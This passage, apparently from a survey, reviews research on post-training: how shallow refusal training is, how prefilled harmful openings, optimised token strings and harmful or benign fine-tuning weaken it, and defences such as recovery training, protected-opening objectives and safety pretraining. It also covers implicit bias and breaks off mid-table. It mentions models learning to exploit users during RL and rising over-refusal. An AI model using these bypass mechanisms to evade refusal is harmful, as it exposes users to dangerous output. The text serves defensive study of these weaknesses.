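The matrix could have learned much more than a superficial preference for certain opening words. It has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, and Chen and colleagues trained it on roughly 3,100 questions from the same four benchmarks (though not the test questions). The safety result suggests that the base model's final vectors already distinguish these harmful requests from other text well enough for a linear map to pick them out. On that reading, the model learned to recognise such requests in pretraining, and post-training connected that recognition to a refusal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reaches a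 similar conclusion about political censorship. The model Yi, for example, internally distinguishes politically sensitive content but does not censor it.

The TruthfulQA result is more puzzling. At 7B, a new output matrix on top of frozen layers recovered nearly the whole gain, which is odd for a test of factual accuracy. Part of the reason is probably the scoring. Under the rules in *TruthfulQA* (2021), an answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. Chen and colleagues also required answers to be informative, which rules out empty replies. It does not rule out a careful, hedged answer in the style of a chatbot, which is a good way to avoid repeating a misconception. (*Judging by the Cover* (2026) deals with a related flaw in truthfulness benchmarks, surface features that give away the answer.)

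Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this reading. They used the 7B models to train a linear add-on whose only input was the base model's highest next-token scores, then attached it to the 13B base model. The TruthfulQA score rose from 0.23 to 0.55, matching what the 13B model reached with its own new matrix. A correction learned from a smaller model is unlikely to contain many facts that the larger one lacks, so most of this gain must come from how the model answers. Style probably doesn't explain the whole effect of post-training, though, because the 13B chat model scored 0.71, and a 16-point gap is hard to attribute to chance even with only 100 test questions.

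The experiment also assumes that superficial changes happen at the end of the network. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. When models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, their internal states separated the two kinds well, but their answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change came during SFT, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. Post-training had left most of the information about the text in place and changed how the model used it, which fits the hypothesis. But retraining the output matrix could easily miss such an early-layer change.

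### Performance that keeps improving

If post-training only teaches style, its benefits should run out once the model has learned the style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked this on tasks with right and wrong answers. They ran SFT on Llama and Mistral base models with between 100 and 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps of reasoning. Scores kept rising, and roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

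$$P = a\,D^{1/b}.$$

For Llama-3 8B on maths, the estimates were $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The curve gives 36% correct with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with the full 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by about 1.095. For coding, where $b$ was 23.43, a doubling multiplies it by only 1.03. The law can't hold indefinitely, since the maths curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples.

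Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors continued to fall. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors, with $r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93 in maths. That comparison rests on four levels of training for one model, so it adds little to the error counts, which are better evidence.

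The most damaging result for LIMA concerns how Zhou and colleagues measured success. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the maths problems and the maths version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24%. Since the LIMA version was only about a third as accurate, these preferences mostly reflected presentation. Human judges might do better, but the flat curve in the LIMA study also came from a language model's ratings of helpfulness, and it may show only that the style had stopped improving.

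They also tried to add new knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ended. They wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each event, and compared the base model with a version that had first been trained on multi-step reasoning with no new facts. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Question | Before | After SFT on the events | With the event in the prompt |
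|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Base | Two-step | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Reasoning-trained | Direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Reasoning-trained | Two-step | 27 | 55 | 71 |

The base model and the reasoning-trained model learned new facts about equally well, although Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model absorb them. The final scores favour the reasoning-trained model, but it was already ahead before it saw any of the events. Supervised fine-tuning on the events added 57 points to the base model's score on direct questions and 49 to the reasoning-trained model's. On two-step questions it added 25 and 28. The direct questions were also the training questions, so those scores test memorisation. Reasoning training helped more clearly when the prompt supplied the fact, roughly doubling the score on two-step questions. Fine-tuning added only about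 fifty of the hundred facts.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) give the latest version of the distinction between style and reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They trained a 1B OLMo model on GSM8K, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. When they corrupted every worked solution in the SFT data, accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. After reinforcement learning it rose to about 60%, the same as when the SFT solutions were correct. They then cut the SFT data to eight three-line examples with wrong arithmetic, such as one giving the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. Accuracy after reinforcement learning was 69.3%, compared with 35.0% when they skipped SFT entirely.

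Eight nonsensical examples can't have taught the model any maths, so they must have helped through their format. (Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%. Wrong sums are unlikely to teach a model more than correct ones, so differences of this size may just be variation between runs.) The later gains came from reinforcement learning on thousands of problems, and they involve much more than style.

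None of this proves that post-training created a new ability. The base model already solved 22% of the problems on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning can raise the probability of lines of reasoning that the model already sometimes produces. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that what matters is whether training makes behaviour within the model's reach more likely or extends that reach. The type of training doesn't settle which of these happened. SFT on good enough demonstrations may teach behaviour the model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only amplify existing behaviour.

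### Measuring superficiality in kilobytes

Much of this disagreement comes from vague terms. Zhou and colleagues did not say how few examples count as few, or how good a score shows that a capability was already present. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both with numbers. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it has access to those weights:

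$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one once the pretrained weights are available. "Short" has no natural cut-off, so the paper plots the best score achieved at each program length.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper bound on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs of three kinds. The first adds a prompt with examples, as URIAL does. The second trains the model on a small dataset stored inside the program, and the third stores a small set of extra weights. They shorten the first two kinds by compressing the text with the model itself, so that text the model already predicts well takes up few bits.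 LIMA's thousand examples and URIAL's prompt can then be compared by their length in bits.

The programs were very short. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and most of that length was probably the code needed to load and run the model. With a 151-kilobyte program, the score was 78.4%, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. For comparison, the pretraining text for the 7B model is about 24 terabytes.

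This explains the power law better. Each point on Raghavendra and colleagues' curve pairs a program length with a score, and reaching a decent score can take little information even if reaching a high one takes much more.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also criticize the output-matrix test. When they retrained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the best they had found. Llama-2's output matrix, for example, has 131 million weights, which at 16 bits each take up 262 megabytes, more than 1,700 times the length of the 151-kilobyte program. So a gap that remains after retraining the matrix need not reflect deep new knowledge, since a much smaller change elsewhere in the model might close it.

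Post-training makes the required program shorter still. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best maths score and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval, which tests instructions such as "use only lowercase". After post-training, anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, because post-training had already done most of what the longer program would otherwise do. Post-training also raised the best score the models could reach. For SmolLM3, a 3B model, the best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

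Some of this may come from familiarity with the tests, because both models' post-training data included material for GSM8K and IFEval. A more basic limitation is that the definition counts the length of a program but ignores how long it runs. A short program can learn to play Go very well from the rules alone by playing against itself millions of times, but we wouldn't say it had that skill at the start. Similarly, a few lines of code that reward correct sums could set off a long run of reinforcement learning. A short program therefore shows that a model needs little outside information to do a task, but doesn't show that the model could already do it.

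The study's three tasks were maths, translation and following instructions. Refusal and factual recall, where easy and hard properties differ most, remain unmeasured. Chen and colleagues' data allow a rough bound for refusal. The URIAL prompt alone reduced Llama-2 7B's harmful answers on AdvBench from 66% to 7%, and it is 671 words long, or about 4 kilobytes before compression. Unrelated facts that the model never learned can't be supplied so compactly, since the program has to contain every one of them.

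## Why is refusal learned quickly and lost quickly?

Post-training can make a model refuse by changing little more than the first few words of its answers, and later training can change those words back. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Their experiments used chat models from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern has mostly held in newer ones.

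### A few opening words

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI set to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma 7B chat model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

To test how much of the safety comes from refusal phrases, the researchers wrote the start of each answer themselves and let a base model continue. Without a supplied opening, the Llama-2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. That rate fell to 14.4% when the answer began with "I apologize" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the longer phrase cut harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had any post-training, but both had learned in pretraining that a refusal is rarely followed by the thing refused.

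Post-training still has to teach the model when to open with this phrase. Qi and colleagues made the decision to refuse when they inserted it, and the base model would presumably continue a refusal of a harmless request just as readily. Chen and colleagues' output-matrix experiment suggests that learning when to refuse is easy too, at least for plainly harmful requests.

A little arithmetic shows why changing the opening is enough. The probability of a particular harmful answer $h$ with $T$ tokens is

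$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\prod_{t=2}^{T} \pi(h_t \mid x, h_{<t}).$$

If training makes the first token of an answer 1,000 times less likely, the whole answer becomes 1,000 times less likely, even if the probability of each later token, given the tokens before it, is the same as in the base model. But if someone supplies the first token, the model is as likely to produce the rest of the answer as the base model is.

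Real models come fairly close to this extreme. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a chat model and its base model at each token of a set of harmful answers. It was far higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that on Llama-3.1-8B it fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. So safety training also changes the model's predictions at later tokens, but much less.

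Some interfaces let the user write the start of the model's answer (prefilling), which directly tests whether safety training affects more than the opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of one were prefilled and 57.0% of the time when forty were, so most of the effect came from the first five. Qi and colleagues argue that several other attacks exploit the same weakness less directly. Optimised strings of tokens are usually designed to make an agreeable opening more likely, and sampling many answers at random will sometimes produce an opening that isn't a refusal.

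### Why training stops at the opening

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. People who write refusals naturally refuse from the first word, rather than writing half of a harmful answer and then declining to finish it. The examples therefore don't show what the model should do when a harmful answer is already partly written.

Reinforcement learning is limited in how well it can fix this, because the reward model can only penalise bad answers that the model writes during training. If a model has learned to refuse at once and starts a harmful answer only once in 10,000 tries, then 10,000 sampled answers will contain about one example of the situation that needs correcting. A model that always refuses immediately gets full reward, so training puts no pressure on it to change what it would write later in an answer.

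There is also a reason why the later words of the refusals themselves teach the model little. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model already expects it to continue as one. Training has little to correct where the model already predicts the right token. For SFT, the gradient at a given position with respect to the model's output scores is $p - e_y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Its length satisfies

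$$\lVert p - e_y \rVert \le \sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y).$$

The gradient is at most 0.014 when the base model gives the correct token a probability of 99%, and at least 0.99 when it gives the token 1%. Lyu and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO, assuming that the base model gives each token a probability close to 100% after some point in the answer.

Real models are less certain than that. Lyu and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token in a refusal rose steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the gradient is still at least half a unit, so the signal weakens but doesn't disappear. Much of the remaining signal probably concerns wording. "I can't help with this" and "I can't assist with this" are equally good refusals, but the loss penalizes one if the training example used the other.

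Bach and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to token position. On their account, early tokens influence everything that follows, so the parameters that produce them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while later tokens contribute only to their own. The two explanations make different predictions about a refusal placed late in an answer, right after harmful text. Lyu and colleagues' account implies that it should be easy to train because the base model would give it a low probability, whereas Bach and colleagues' account implies a weak signal because it comes late. Qi and colleagues trained on refusals of this kind and found that a few hundred were enough for a large effect, which favours Lyu and colleagues' explanation.

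### How quickly refusal disappears

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradient argument explains the speed. The chat model has been trained to give the opening of a harmful answer a low probability, so those tokens have the largest loss and the largest gradients. The rest of the answer needs little training because the model already gives it a high probability once the answer has begun.

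Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data, such as general instructions, coding tasks, school maths and medical exam questions. They trained each model on five datasets with three random seeds, mostly using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They counted a model's refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests it gave real help with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

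| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled before | Runs that weakened refusal (of 15) | Fulfilled after those runs | Fulfilled after the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 | 11.8–47.6% | 0.3–8.3% |
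| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 | 13.2–35.8% | 0.7–11.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |

The "before" column is also a fair picture of how well open chat models refuse plain requests in late 2026. Six of the eight gave real help with about 3% or less. (The requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench, two old public sets that developers may well have trained against.)

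How much refusal weakened depended heavily on the kind of training data. Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the first seven models in the table, while maths and medical questions mostly had little effect. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where maths training raised harmful answers by 23 to 35 points. Training all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did. On the three instruction-style datasets, it left Llama-3.1-8B fulfilling between 53.5% and 84.4% of harmful requests.

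Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal without erasing its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on each original chat model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, even in models that fulfilled most harmful requests. The distinction weakened a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins. In the models with weakened refusal, the gap there between harmful and harmless requests, measured in standard deviations, had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the others.

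Some of that shrinkage is a side effect of any fine-tuning. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harmfulness, also worked less well at that position, keeping 58% of its separation in the weakened models and 72% in the others. But the harmfulness reading followed refusal much more closely. Across all 138 fine-tuned models, its rank correlation with the rise in harmful answers was −0.87. A probe shows what information a model's state contains, not whether the model uses it. Still, the simplest reading is that these models recognise the request as harmful but have partly lost the link from recognition to refusal.

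Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions from Alpaca and a similar dataset, Dolly, but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. This harmed safety far less than fine-tuning on the original answers. The damage therefore comes mainly from learning to answer in a new way. A model's own answers are already likely under the model, so training on them does little to change how it begins a response.

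### How much the results vary

The size of the loss varies widely between studies. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca raised the share of plain harmful requests it fulfilled from 0.7% to at least 34%. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned the same model, also on Alpaca, and the average success rate of three optimised attacks rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Legal, engineering and cybersecurity data raised that rate by between 1.2 and 2.9 points, and two harmful datasets raised it by 23.7 and 42.9 points.

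Pandey and colleagues trained more gently, using a quarter of the learning rate and stopping once the loss reached a set level. They also used a different measure, and a model's response to plain requests can change while its response to attacks that already worked stays much the same. Their scores are all multiples of 1.25 points, which is consistent with a test of 80 prompts, so the smallest increases may come from a single prompt. The difference between harmful and benign data is much too large for that to matter.

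The same training recipe gives different results from one run to the next. With the model and dataset fixed, Cao and colleagues' three seeds differed in harmful answers by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds counted as weakening refusal and others did not. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, two runs with identical data and settings fulfilled 73% and 82% of harmful requests, though part of that gap comes from randomness in generating the answers. A defence that looks five points better than another after one run of each may therefore not be better.

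This makes it hard to say how much the training objective matters. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives for fine-tuning on harmless tasks. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the resulting models were about equally vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. With several hundred thousand tokens of maths, they diverged under one well-known role-play attack, and plain SFT and DPO did worst. Two other methods held up better on Llama-3.1-8B after 800,000 tokens:

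- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds to SFT a term that pushes down rejected answers, ended with an attack success rate of 8.7% and 60.0% accuracy in maths.
- Inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour so that the model ties the behaviour to the request, ended with 9.3% and 73.5%.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective becomes a main driver of robustness as training gets longer. Their averages over all attacks and training lengths support this less strongly. On maths, the average attack success rate was 6.8% for ORPO and 8.5% for SFT, but it was highest, at 11.5%, for a KL penalty, which they recommend as protective. On the other three datasets, every method scored between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. The methods also differed in their training data, because ORPO and DPO both saw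 unsafe answers as rejected examples and SFT did not.

The clearest difference may be between imitation and reinforcement learning. SFT can train a model to give any answer, however unlikely, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) therefore describes earlier safety training as a buffer, because a model that hardly ever starts behaving harmfully gives later training little harmful behaviour to reward. In one training environment, two 7B base models learned to exploit users or the task in harmful ways about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or none of this. In other environments safety training had the opposite effect, so the buffer isn't reliable. The same mechanism also keeps safety training shallow, because behaviour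 that never appears during training is neither rewarded nor penalised.

### Training the model to recover

If the training examples never show a refusal in the middle of an answer, the obvious remedy is to write some that do. Qi and colleagues made 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model trained on the refusal alone, and half the time on the refusal placed after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. A sentence of instructions that breaks off into an apology reads oddly, so neither human writers nor the model would produce one unprompted. The researchers also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep it helpful.

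Two later methods go further. Bach and colleagues looked for tokens in the middle of harmful answers that the base model still scores higher than the chat model does, and trained the model to give them lower scores. Most of these tokens were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and hardly any were harmful in themselves. In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning. They gave the model a harmful opening to continue and penalised it for every further token that a probe classified as harmful, so the best strategy was to abandon the harmful answer immediately.

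| Method | Model | Success of forced harmful openings, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples (Qi and colleagues), 5 tokens | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Recovery examples, 40 tokens | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Completing later positions (Bach and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Completing later positions | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Completing later positions | Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
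| Completing later positions | Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (Zhou, Song and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 27.1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.2% | 0% |

The studies used different openings and requests, so only the before and after figures within a row are comparable. Still, the newer models in Bach and colleagues' tests were far easier to derail than Llama-2. Better refusal of plain requests evidently did not come with deeper refusal. When Bach and colleagues also tried recovery examples on Llama-2, the success rate was 0.8%, about the same as with their own more elaborate method.

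Deeper refusals also help against other attacks, but less than they help against forced openings. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples cut the success rate of attacks using an optimised string of tokens from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. After Zhou, Song and colleagues' training, forced openings never worked on Llama-2, but six other attacks still succeeded between 6% and 26% of the time. A model with deep refusals can still fail to detect that a disguised request is harmful.

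Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model after a forced opening. Zhou, Song and colleagues trained a probe to detect harmful requests at the end of the request. It was over 98% accurate there, but its accuracy dropped almost to chance once the model had a compliant opening in place. They conclude that the model no longer recognizes the harm. But a probe trained at one position can also fail at another because the model stores the information differently there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports this second explanation. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, even deep into the text, brought back a clear harm signal that the ordinary tokens around it lacked, so the model could still access the information.

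The order of training examples may matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer was under a safety-trained model than under the same model without that training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average difference in log probability was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 when training proceeded in stages. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with the standard method and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training. Even the standard method therefore had a clear effect this far into an answer, so how "shallow" safety training is varies by degree.

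### Protecting the opening

Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse approach, which accepts that safety depends on the first few tokens and tries to keep later fine-tuning from changing them. Their objective multiplies the usual gradient at each token $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the chat model before fine-tuning, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical and the weight is 1. As a token becomes more likely than it was, the weight shrinks, and $\beta_t$ sets how fast. Qi and colleagues used $\beta_t = 2$ for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for everything after the fifth. Once training has made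 a token ten times more likely, the weight is about 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Training on the opening therefore nearly stops, while the rest of the answer goes on changing almost normally.

With this objective, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples, against 88.9% with ordinary SFT. After fine-tuning on a harmless summarising task, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%. The model learned to summarise almost as well as with ordinary SFT, though its maths accuracy after maths training was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This is good evidence that safety depends mostly on the opening of an answer, since protecting five tokens preserved nearly all of it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose this objective, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use a different one.

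### Reasoning before answering

A model that thinks about a request before answering can decide whether to refuse before it writes the opening phrase of its answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent and then commit to a decision that controls the rest of the answer. The trained model then differs from the base model throughout the assessment, and the difference fades after the decision. Safety still depends on an early stretch of text, but no longer on a single stock phrase that can be suppressed.

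Reasoning about safety doesn't help much if it doesn't change the answer. In Bach and colleagues' tests of Qwen-3-8B with forced openings, 145 of 384 answers contained explicit reasoning about safety, but 136 of those were still harmful, usually because the reasoning came after the harmful content. After they trained the model, 231 answers contained such reasoning, and 196 of those were safe.

All these remedies could make a model refuse too much, and general tests of usefulness would hardly reveal it. Qi and colleagues' recovery training only slightly lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday requests, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But over-refusal shows up mainly on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and everyday requests include few of them. Olmo 3's long run of reinforcement learning made the model refuse more attacks, but also more of the harmless prompts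 that resemble them.

### Building safety into pretraining

If post-training leaves safety near the surface, developers could start safety training earlier, during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this with a 1.7B-parameter model called SafeLM. They filtered the pretraining text with a safety classifier, rewrote harmful web pages with added context, turned harmful prompts into dialogues that end in refusal, and tagged unsafe passages so the model could steer away from them. Attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

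Whether this kind of safety outlasts later training depends on whether that training is harmful. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled SafeLM's behaviour into an ordinary model of the same size, and the result withstood fine-tuning on maths better than a version with conventional safety training. Similarly, in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, a model whose pretraining ended with safety-related text kept more of its refusals. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtered models from Maini and colleagues' project did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. In *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), both SafeLM and a conventionally trained model gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time after such fine-tuning.

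Li, Tang and colleagues propose teaching the model to check its own output. They inserted a short label, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every hundred words or so of pretraining text, and did the same in SFT. Their 1.7B model labeled its own answers as it wrote them and stopped when the label was "Unsafe". It gave harmful answers to 0% of test requests after harmless fine-tuning and to 7% after harmful fine-tuning.

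Those figures are for a setup in which the provider stays in control, mixing a little of the original safety data into the user's dataset and prompting the model to start each answer with a verdict. Without these two measures, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Pretraining still helped. A version that learned the verdicts only in post-training kept the habit equally well under harmless fine-tuning but lost it quickly under harmful fine-tuning. It also caught fewer unsafe answers, 80.4% against 91.2% for the pretrained version. The pretrained version's over-refusal was modest but higher, since 5.1% of the answers it flagged were safe, more than double the other version's 2.3%.

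*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes a lighter approach, adding synthetic text to the usual pretraining mix to influence the model's predictions of how an AI will behave. This made the model better aligned before post-training and had only a marginal effect on its general capabilities.

Keeping knowledge out of a model has worked much better than training it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9B models from scratch after deleting documents on biology topics that could be relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed about 8% to 9% of documents, and a more selective filter used less than 1% of the total training compute. General abilities didn't noticeably suffer. The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated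 Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, but the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge after the same treatment.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that knowledge and behaviour come from different sources. Specialised facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of those documents, and an attacker then has to teach the model the facts from scratch. But almost any text in which someone answers a question will teach a model to go along with requests.

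An experiment by Li, Tang and colleagues supports this and shows how filtering can fail even for knowledge. They trained small models on an invented world of drugs and their effects, where saying what a drug does counted as safe but naming a drug that causes a given injury counted as harmful. When they deleted every harmful statement from the pretraining data, the model still answered 43.2% of harmful questions after harmless fine-tuning, because it could work backwards from the safe statements. Deleting every mention of an injury brought that rate close to zero but also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

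Even thorough filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions on the missing topics when the prompt included the relevant passage, so a model with a search tool could recover much of what the filter removed. Adding a post-training safeguard initially prevented this, but none of their models resisted fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer.

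## Does training remove bias or only its open expression?

Post-training can almost eliminate a model's agreement with stereotypes while leaving many of its stereotyped associations in place. Most tests of association force the model to choose between groups, so it is harder to tell how much of this gap is bias and how much comes from the tests. Experiments in which models make decisions about people provide better evidence, although most of the models tested are now old.

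### Testing directly and indirectly

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures explicit bias by asking models whether they agree with statements such as that men relate to career as women relate to family, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". "Agree" and "strongly agree" count as stereotyped, so a model that always answers "neutral" scores zero.

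Implicit tests are based on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing keys. Someone who sorts faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when it shares one with "unpleasant" presumably associates flowers with pleasant things. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, replaced reaction times with choices. Their prompt lists words like "wedding" and "salary" in random order and tells the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is

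$$\frac{\text{home words given to Julia}}{\text{all home words}} + \frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all office words}} - 1.$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and random answers average zero. In a version about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. With "black" and "white" as the choices, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for the maximum score of 1. Yet GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on standard tests. On BBQ questions where the correct answer was that the text didn't contain enough information, it chose that answer 98% of the time.

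Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight chat models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar gap in seven models, in both English and Spanish. The models showed no bias against transgender people when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". ("Implicit" here describes the test. It doesn't mean that a model has unconscious attitudes.)

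### Bias scores during preference training

Zhao and colleagues trained the 1B and 3B Llama-3.2 base models with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data, measuring explicit and implicit bias every 100 steps, or 3,200 examples. Explicit bias fell almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed roughly level. The fall in explicit bias differs from the result of Li and colleagues, who had found that agreement with stereotypes rose after more general preference training.

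Training ended once one kind of bias had nearly disappeared, so we don't know whether implicit bias would have changed with more training. The harmlessness data also presumably did little to train the models to pair names with words differently.

Among Llama base models with 1B to 405B parameters, explicit bias scores fell as models grew, to 0.03 at 405B, while implicit bias scores rose to about 0.72. The table gives both scores for two post-trained models, as the share of answers that were stereotyped.

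| Stereotype | GPT-4o, explicit | GPT-4o, implicit | Llama-3.1-405B Instruct, explicit | Llama-3.1-405B Instruct, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
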